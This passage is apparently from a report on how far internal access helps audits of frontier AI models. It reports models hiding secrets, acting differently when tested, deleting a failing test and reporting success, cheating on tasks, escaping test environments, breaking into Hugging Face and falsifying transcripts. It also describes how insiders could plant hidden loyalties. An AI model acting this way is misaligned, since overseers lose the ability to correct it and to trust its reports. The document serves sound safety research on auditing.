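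A later test on the same 56 models also found that audits can reveal a lot without full access. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares two methods of detecting what fine-tuning has changed. One analyses how the model's weights differ before and after fine-tuning, and the other compares the scores that two models assign to each possible next word. The methods performed about equally well, and the second also worked without the original model. The paper calls the second method black-box, but access to next-word scores counts as grey-box on the scale used by Casper and colleagues.

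### What prompting alone would have found

A white-box tool can appear useful only because the auditor has not tried the obvious prompts. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might be given ten attributes of a car and decide whether to buy it, with only one to four of the attributes affecting the decision. A third of the models were trained to explain their rule truthfully, a third to explain it falsely, and a third were not trained to explain it.

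The auditor was again a language model. It received ten of the target's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 more. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Evidence beyond the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | False explanations | No explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 73.1 | 76.4 |
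| Best gradient-based tool | 79.4 | 78.7 | 79.7 |

When the model's explanations of itself were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were not, gradients added about three to five points. With only three sample decisions instead of ten, the best gradient tool added about ten points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which maps the path of a computation through the network, gave no reliable benefit.

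Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed, by checking whether a tool's score for each attribute depended on the attribute being part of the hidden rule. Membership of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the best gradient tool's scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in the sparse autoencoder and logit-lens scores. The logit-lens scores depended mostly on which attribute was being scored. A car's colour, for example, shows up in the activations whether or not the model uses it to decide, whereas the gradient reflects the colour's effect on the decision.

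Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. A tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information in its output about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor can already get from the sample decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. I is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and internal access cannot improve the prediction.

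Cywiński and colleagues got similar results with models trained to keep secrets. They trained one model, for instance, to tailor its advice to the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. Prefilling and having the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three kinds of model they built. Tools that read activations also helped, but less. When someone asks directly about a secret, the model can refuse without using the secret in its computation, which leaves little trace of the secret in the activations.

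### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary models rather than models with planted faults. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and had an AI agent look for surprising answers. The agent then edited the prompts in different ways to find out what had caused each one. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. After the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

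A second agent then read the original conversation and predicted whether a given one of these edits would change the behaviour. Some agents had only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two main models tested.

A weak auditor probably doesn't explain the result. Claude Opus 4.8 made the predictions, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same overall result. Claude Fable 5 also adjusted each tool's prompts and settings overnight, without success. Karvonen was the first author of the paper that introduced activation oracles, so he had no obvious reason to want them to fail. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other. For edits that did change the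 behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

The task differs from a real audit in three important ways. Anyone who can query a model can try the edited prompt, so an auditor would not need to predict the result. The agent in this test also knew which behaviour to explain, while in AuditBench white-box tools were most useful for suggesting where to look. The researchers also excluded tools that alter activations, since using these could come close to running the experiment itself.

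Barez and colleagues, citing work by Karvonen, conclude that activation oracles and similar tools do not yet clearly help automated investigators. The tools are still changing, though. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended the natural language autoencoder to use activations from several layers and make fewer false claims. This improved its results on auditing tasks such as telling whether a hint had misled a model, but training it for longer made it worse at some of these tasks.

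### Altering a model to expose what prompts miss

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, asked whether evaluators could alter a model to anticipate failures that some undiscovered prompt would cause. They applied eight methods of *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, to Llama 3 8B. The target was knowledge of biology that could help someone do harm. They saved the model at eight stages of each training run and added one published model, for a total of 65 models.

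They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that searched for prompts and six that altered the weights or activations. Llama 3 8B originally scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. One of the unlearning methods reduced that to 24%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%. An auditor who could only use prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone, even though tampering could recover all of it.

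The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a further check, the UK AI Security Institute ran a prompt attack that most of the other researchers could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Some of the prompt attacks used gradients, so an auditor limited to queries could not have run all of them.

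Fine-tuning is therefore useful for a pessimistic estimate of what prompts might achieve. Tampering is less clearly useful for forecasting. Che and colleagues tried to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under other attacks. Adding tampering results to the prompt results modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83.

The 65 models are also much less varied than 65 separately trained models would be, because all of them came from a single base model and 64 were successive stages of eight training runs. The strongest fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, so some of the recovered score could be new learning, although a model can learn little in 16 steps. An auditor who fine-tunes a closed-weight model that customers cannot fine-tune may also recover an ability that no prompt would bring out, and so overstate the danger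 from ordinary users.

In the o3 experiment described earlier, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the model's written reasoning instead of its weights. Covert actions nearly doubled when they removed passages about being in a test. If the higher rate is closer to how o3 would behave in real use, a tester who did not edit the reasoning would have missed nearly half of the covert actions.

That condition may well not hold. The researchers also tried inserting such passages, but the two comparisons started from very different rates, 13.2% and 24.5%, so they do not measure the same effect. Deleting a passage may also remove other considerations that influenced the model, or leave reasoning that it would not have written. The researchers already knew which behaviour to count, so the experiment did not test whether deeper access helps an auditor discover an unknown fault. Still, it is the only one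 of these comparisons that used a model that was at the frontier when OpenAI released it. Apollo Research also notes that Anthropic saw some increase in misbehaviour when it suppressed awareness of testing inside Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

### From planted faults to frontier models

Most of the other evidence comes from open-weight models with one billion to 70 billion weights, in which researchers had planted a fault through brief fine-tuning. This kind of training can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. Cywiński and colleagues found this problem in an early draft of their own work, for which they had trained some models only on material related to the secret. The white-box tools did unrealistically well at finding one model's secret word. After the researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data, white-box and black-box techniques both mostly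 failed to get the word when the auditor asked for it directly.

Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the way a quirk is planted affects whether an audit finds it. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, across 61 small models and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Using activation oracles, an automated investigator identified the quirk an average of 41.1% of the time in the first set of models. The rate was 16.3% in models that acquired the quirk by imitating the first set's answers. It was 10.8% in models where the researchers had added the quirk during a normal stage of training, which is probably closer to how an unintended fault would arise in a commercial model. The best results usually came from comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor of a frontier model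 may not have.

These findings suggest that planted faults make white-box tools look better than they are, but careless planting can also make them look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that fine-tuning often damages a model's general abilities. In one set of models, the logit lens revealed more about the planted quirk in those that had kept more of their general knowledge. They also audited 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning. All three white-box tools they tested helped an auditor that could already send prompts when the bias concerned the patient's race, but honesty steering lowered the average audit score by 0.21 on a scale from one to five when it concerned age. Applying a single correction to all white-box results would therefore be a mistake.

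Planted faults also help black-box tools. In AuditBench, the raw-text tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had just been trained on 40,000 documents about their own hidden behaviour, and the tool works by getting a model to produce that sort of text. If a fault emerged by accident, the model would not have been trained on such documents. Both kinds of audit can be misled, by an amount that depends on how the fault arose.

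The success rates and the ranking of tools in these experiments are therefore poor guides to an audit of a frontier model. The demonstrations that an audit can fail are more informative. Che and colleagues showed that a model can pass a search for dangerous prompts while keeping nearly all of the dangerous knowledge, and that failure doesn't seem specific to small models. The prefilling results show that an auditor can sometimes get a secret out of a model without looking inside it, though a frontier model might resist better.

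Most of the planted faults don't involve evaluation awareness, which is the strongest current reason to want internal access. A model in AuditBench flatters its users whether or not it suspects a test, so a patient auditor with enough prompts will probably catch it. Varied prompts would help much less against a model that behaved well whenever it noticed an auditor. To compare the two kinds of audit under those conditions, a developer would have to give one of its strongest models a fault that disappears under testing, add some innocent decoys, and give several teams the same training data and time but different access to the internals. The closest experiment so far is Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 game, but Haiku 3.5 was a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

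## What developers do with access to their own models

Developers can run gradient searches, probes or fine-tuning on their own frontier models without anyone's permission. Anthropic reports some of this work in its *system cards*, the documents a developer releases with a new model to describe its testing. For the Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview cards, Anthropic used internal access to study whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

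### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

The Mythos Preview card (2026) describes how Anthropic staff looked for test awareness in the model's activations. An automated system wrote pairs of prompts that were similar except in one respect, such as whether an agent in the story recognises that someone is testing it. The staff recorded the model's activations on both prompts and subtracted one set from the other. The difference was a pattern, or *direction*, associated with recognising a test.

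Suppose a model has only two activations, which average 5 and 2 on the prompts about recognised tests and 3 and 2 on the others. The differences are 2 and 0, so only the first activation distinguishes the two groups of prompts. To suppress this signal, the staff subtract a fixed amount, say 1, from the first activation whenever the model runs. Activations of 4.6 and 7 then become 3.6 and 7, and the rest of the network computes its answer from the altered numbers. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to normal when the subtraction stops.

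Anthropic derived three directions this way, representing recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Staff suppressed them at every layer of an early version of Mythos Preview, with a strength of about a tenth of the typical size of the activations in the middle layer. Much stronger suppression garbled the output. They then reran their automated behavioural audits, in which an AI investigator leads the model through invented scenarios and a judge scores its conduct.

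With these directions suppressed, the model talked less about being tested and misbehaved moderately more. It became noticeably more willing to help people misuse it and followed harmful instructions from the company deploying it slightly more often. Its average deception score rose a little, though no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. Anthropic had used the same general method on Opus 4.6 and also found some increase in misbehaviour.

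Subtracting any pattern from a model's activations might make it behave oddly, so the staff repeated the procedure with patterns unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These had smaller effects or no statistically significant effects.

The experiments do not show whether the test-awareness direction also represents something else. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime is probably either a tester or a criminal, so a model may represent "this is a test" and "this request is suspicious" in similar ways. Suppressing the direction could then make the model less suspicious of everyone. That would explain why cooperation with misuse rose most and deception hardly changed, even if the model had not been behaving better because it thought it was being tested. Distinguishing these explanations would take further experiments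 with the same internal access.

### How often the model suspected a test silently

Anthropic also measured how often Mythos Preview seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. Staff used an *activation verbaliser*, which turns activations into short plain-language descriptions. They applied it at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming answer. They then used a judge model to find descriptions such as "a simulated AI safety evaluation". They had already removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring.

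In one scenario, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal online marketplace, and the user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the real dangers of nuclear proliferation. The verbaliser described the conversation as a safety evaluation with a manipulative user. The transcript alone gave no reason to think the model suspected a test.

No awareness appeared in 83.0% of the turns, some appeared in 7.6%, and 9.4% were ambiguous. Apollo Research reports that the awareness was unspoken in 6.5% of turns and spoken in 0.8%. In the remaining 0.3%, it presumably appeared in both the text and the activations.

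These percentages look small partly because Anthropic counts individual turns. The share is higher when it counts conversations, because one suspicious turn is enough to mark a whole conversation.

| Model and method | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, verbaliser | 6.5% | Audit turns with unspoken awareness |
| Mythos Preview, written output | 0.8% | Audit turns with spoken awareness |
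| Mythos Preview, verbaliser | Up to 28.7% | Separate conversations within the audits with any unspoken awareness |
| Mythos Preview, verbaliser | About 0.3% | Turns in Anthropic's own coding sessions with unspoken awareness |
| Claude model, natural language autoencoders | 16% | Not stated by Apollo Research |

The 16% figure comes from more recent work by Anthropic with natural language autoencoders. Apollo reports that the autoencoders' explanations showed signs of awareness 16% "of the time", although the model never mentioned it. Apollo does not say whether this means 16% of turns, conversations or tests, so the figure does not establish that awareness rose from 6.5%.

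The coding sessions served as a control. Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns and found silent awareness of being tested in seven and spoken awareness in none, so the verbaliser does not label every turn a test. But coding sessions rarely involve high-stakes requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model might mistake real use for a test more often when the stakes are higher.

Anthropic saw no obvious difference in behavior between the scenarios that prompted the most silent awareness and the rest. This is weak evidence that silent awareness has little effect on behavior, because the scenarios differed in many other ways. The suppression experiment is a better test because it changes the activations while keeping the scenario the same.

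The developer can also look inside a model during training. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff found a case where the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. On roughly 10% of the tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, the verbaliser produced phrases about how a grader would view this, although the model wrote nothing about grading. Anthropic did not test whether these apparent thoughts affected what the model did. Unlike an evaluator who receives the finished model, a developer that finds such a case can change the training.

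### The latest system cards and what outsiders can check

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists sections of the system card on white-box tests, whether the model protects its goals from training, and how well it can control its written reasoning.

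For the white-box tests, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the model's awareness of testing from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% isn't comparable with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, which is a share of turns rather than whole transcripts and was scored differently.

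According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A choice shaped by awareness might be a refusal the model would not otherwise have made, or only a remark that the scenario seems artificial. Such a refusal would mean the audits overstate how safe the model is. Readers outside Anthropic can question the definition of the score, as cheema does, but they need the activations to recalculate it.

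They can still test part of the effect with prompts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a rigged environment with an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, and in 7% with an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author ran the experiment in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative. The experiment also measures the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model working it out silently.

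Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, an earlier chance to examine Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) based its observations on access through an interface and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation concerned the model's ability to do AI research, so it did not independently check the white-box results.

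OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's own use of its models. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI also reported that people can learn less from the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than from that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding is a measurement of text, but it is relevant to how much the company needs its probes. Outsiders can test how prompting affects a public model, but they need a company's cooperation to test how well its probes work on internal traffic.

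Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers turned towards practical safety problems in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, describes their move away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and towards methods whose usefulness they can measure. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the example of Anthropic's work on test awareness in an earlier Claude Sonnet model, where simple changes to the activations had worked better than more complex methods. This is a research strategy, not a set of test results for Gemini 4, Google's current model family.

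Readers therefore can't use the three companies' accounts to rank how thoroughly each examines its models. They can learn more about a particular model from Anthropic's scores than from OpenAI's list of monitoring layers or Google's research strategy. But they have to trust those scores, including the judge's decision about whether awareness affected a choice.

### Internal tools in production and in investigations

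On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that models increasingly reason internally, without putting it into words. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As this ability grows, a monitor that reads only text will miss more.

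Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which would have to catch dangerous behaviour even if every other safeguard failed. The Mythos Preview results show why relying on them in that way would be risky. Anthropic's probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. In the case of the deleted test file, a sparse autoencoder showed a feature related to knowingly breaking rules but nothing about a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the autoencoder was too small, but it had no independent record of the model's computation to confirm this.

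False alarms are another difficulty, because serious misbehaviour is rare. After finding that Claude models had entered real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. These scans read transcripts, but a monitor that reads activations would have the same problem. If it wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, it would raise about 481,000 false alarms over a collection of this size. An imperfect monitor that uses little compute can still be useful if something more accurate checks what it flags, which is how OpenAI's layers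 appear to work.

Internal tools are also useful after an incident, when investigators know which moment to examine. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic investigated its own model and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report. Lindsey cites the investigation as an example of work that needs interpretability, because it depended on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A transcript shows what a model did but may not show whether it recognised the action as a transgression. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model recognises some of its reckless actions as transgressive while it carries them out.

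A company may be unable or unwilling to use this access when the need arises. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The blogger James Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability, and he says OpenAI's 51 pages don't mention them either (*Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026). The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

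METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. Henry concludes that, as far as the reports show, nobody read the model's internals, though the reports might omit such work. The case also does not show that interpretability would have prevented the breach. Simpler monitoring might have been enough. OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier.

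### Who holds the access inside a company

Not every employee of a developer has white-box access to its models. A few staff, or the automated systems they manage, must be able to handle the weight files to store the model and load it onto machines. Some of them could copy the files if security failed. Interpretability researchers need to read and alter activations, but they can do so through an internal service without handling the files. An outside auditor might receive the same de facto white-box access. Other employees use the model much as customers do, or see only test results.

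The groups with the widest access to results are the easiest to identify from Anthropic's documents. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) because they were commercially sensitive or might help people misuse its models. It made the full text available to an internal stress-testing team, to technical employees more broadly and to METR, and asked the stress-testing team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate. People with the full text could question Anthropic's conclusions even if they could not run probes on its models.

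Developers' staff also widely use their models for ordinary work. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* says that staff use Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company deployed the model internally before releasing it. Employees may also use models that nobody outside can query. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. Being able to chat with such a model is only black-box access, but outsiders do not have it.

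The people who could copy or change the weights matter most for security. The February report includes controls against weight theft among Anthropic's protections for Opus 4.6 and devotes about two pages to weight security. A count of staff with "access" would mean little unless it distinguished the ability to copy the weights from the ability to change them. An engineer who launches training runs might be unable to copy the weights out of the company's systems but still able to alter the model that everyone uses. Preventing copying protects against theft but doesn't show who approved the last round of fine-tuning.

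OpenAI's statement after the Hugging Face breach shows that even a lab's own researchers may lack access to a model. How well an employee can judge a model's safety therefore depends on whether they have that access. If only the team that trained a model can examine it, other employees are in much the same position as an outside auditor who receives a summary.

### The risk that insiders plant hidden loyalties

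Someone who can change a model's weights could train it to favour a particular person, company or government and to hide that it does so. The model might give slightly biased advice, leave a weakness in code it writes for a rival, or ignore safeguards when its secret beneficiary asks. Some insiders would find this *hidden loyalty* more valuable than a stolen copy of the model, because the altered model would run inside every organisation that used it.

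An insider can plant a hidden behaviour in a model without understanding its weights, just as developers can train a model without understanding them. The insider needs examples of the behaviour and enough control over training to include them. In AuditBench, brief fine-tuning was enough to plant behaviours that an auditing agent usually missed when it could only chat with the model. An insider could make detection even harder by choosing a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

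A loyalty that someone secretly planted in one model might also pass to later models. Anthropic uses its models to write code and generate data, and a disloyal model could tamper with either. The February *Risk Report* considers similar routes, including poisoned training data and hidden weaknesses in code, but as things a misaligned AI might do by itself. Tampering that resulted from a planted loyalty could look much the same, and the person who planted it might be able to explain the tampering away.

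It would be harder to plant a hidden loyalty in a frontier model than in the Llama models in AuditBench. More people work on its training, later training may weaken the planted behaviour, and staff who use the model every day may notice something odd. A loyalty that often affects the model's behaviour is easier to find, while one that needs a rare trigger gives the insider fewer chances to benefit. A rarely triggered loyalty could still be worth planting if a single well-timed act mattered enough.

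Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, in less than one of its 186 pages, that risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It also covers monitoring of internal use, reviews of proposed code changes, and weight security. Code review can stop a lone insider from adding an unauthorised step to training if the change goes through review and the reviewer is independent. Controls on copying the weights do much less to prevent this, because the insider doesn't need to copy them.

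After training, a developer can also look for a planted loyalty by comparing saved versions of the model from each stage. This kind of comparison usually worked best for Szablewski and colleagues. Staff could find where a suspicious behaviour first appeared, then check the training data and approvals for that stage. An outsider with only the finished weights could not do this.

These checks work best against one employee acting alone. They are much weaker if senior managers order the change, because the same managers may control who can review the code, see the training records and publish the result. Reviewers inside the company would have to defy their employer to object. An outside auditor could object more freely, but would need the training records and earlier versions of the model as well as access to the current one.

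## What outside evaluators and auditors receive

External evaluators, organisations other than the developer that test a model, usually get a few days with a new model before its release, through an interface that returns text. In some recent evaluations they have also received the model's full reasoning and the developer's answers to written questions. They seldom get training records or earlier versions of the weights. An *auditor* is an external evaluator that checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Six American companies have promised to hire one by December 31, 2026, but their published commitments do not mention access to a model's internals.

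### From contract to publication

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers that share non-public information with outside evaluators typically write a separate contract each time, and the public rarely sees the terms. The developer can strongly influence an evaluation's timing and scope, and what the evaluator publishes. The evaluator METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

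METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the best-documented outside evaluations. METR (2026) reports that it could query the final model and a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims.

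METR used this access mainly to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is far beyond the range in which the tests are reliable. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had measured and shared.

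OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve METR's report. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone after their review. The evaluation of GPT-5 a year earlier went much the same way. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on August 1, 2025, and published on August 7. Lucas Sato of METR later said it had redacted details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He said the redactions did not affect the conclusions.

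For Claude Mythos 5.2, by contrast, METR had the last word on the summary in the system card, although Anthropic could edit the draft.

METR also explains that an evaluator who queries a model before its release can't tell whether the model behaves better or has become better at hiding misbehaviour. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol had some fairly obvious bad habits, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour and had not trained the model to hide it in its chain of thought. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

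### What evaluators have had to work with

The access OpenAI lists for GPT-5.6 Sol includes neither fine-tuning nor activations, so METR could not train the model further or run probes or gradient searches. METR could read the model's written reasoning and see how the model behaved with fewer safeguards.

Two evaluators of the same model may also receive different access. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning for METR. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute had the full chain of thought only for the Anthropic models in the same study. Evaluators often have little time as well. *Expanding External Access to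 Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evaluation practice, notes that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Evaluator | What the evaluator had |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Apollo Research, in a joint project with OpenAI | The model's reasoning, with the ability to edit it |
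| GPT-5 | METR | The model's reasoning and answers to an "assurance checklist" |
| GPT-5 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than the full chain of thought |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | The full chain of thought |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week before release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Raw chain of thought, a "railfree" version and questionnaire answers, but no fine-tuning or activations listed |
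| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Queries through an interface and some information from Anthropic |

The o3 project comes closest to internal access because it involved editing the model's reasoning, which Apollo Research points out is not possible through a standard black-box interface. But the edits were to text, not activations, and were part of a research collaboration rather than a test that a release depended on. The other entries in the table involve no more than queries, variants and information, which fits the survey's finding that developers often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access.

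Evaluators have had more success getting access to companies' internal documents and staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic shared the unredacted report, an internal review of it and written answers. METR (2025) also interviewed key employees. For the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk through automated research, and later updated its review. METR (2026) published both versions with an appendix on how they differ, which helps readers judge how much its opinion changed after further contact with Anthropic.

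METR has also tested models that the public cannot use. For its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each contributed their most capable internal models and much non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The report lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly did something its users did not want, such as escaping a test environment or faking results.

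The longest visits were to test the companies' defences. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. An employee of METR and another from Redwood Research then did the same at OpenAI, and the results came out in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Three weeks is several times as long as Apollo had for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the testers were studying safeguards the companies rely on. They did not need to understand the model's activations to show that an agent could get past a monitor.

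### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for these arrangements. They describe an evaluation by how deeply the evaluator can examine the model, how much the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. They combine the first two into three levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
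| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The information that outside evaluators and auditors receive mostly falls under the outside-the-box access described earlier. For example, an evaluator who knows that a company tested a fine-tuned variant can tell whether the published score applies to the model on sale.

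Grey-box access can make even a simple test more accurate. Suppose a model gives the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers must ask the question about 100 times to estimate that rate to within nine percentage points at 95% confidence. If the evaluator can also see the probability of each possible next word, a single query gives the rate, provided the answer is one word and the model doesn't reason first. This saving matters when an evaluator has thousands of questions and only a few days to test them.

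Actual arrangements don't always fit these levels. Charnock and colleagues count access to a chain of thought and to a version without refusals as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only text. By that definition, METR had AL1 access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it received more than minimal information through the questionnaire. A company could also give an evaluator white-box access with almost no information. Developers' reports would be more useful if they described each part separately instead of giving a single level.

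Too little time can make the other two much less useful. Evaluators need time to design tests for a particular model, fix the ones that fail and run them again. Fine-tuning a large model well can take weeks, so an auditor with full access for four days might learn little from it. Evaluators had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or at most about five working days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with EU law, refers to 20 business days, which is at least four times as long. Developers have reasons to resist longer evaluations, which take up more of their employees' time and may interfere with release schedules. Finding a serious problem late in the evaluation can also be very inconvenient for them.

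The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, though they expect the standards to change. Apollo Research argues that, at least for tests of whether people could lose control of a model, the state of the art should already include access to fine-tuning, raw chains of thought, versions with weaker safeguards and intermediate activations. This is stricter than the reading by Charnock and colleagues, who would put fine-tuning at AL3.

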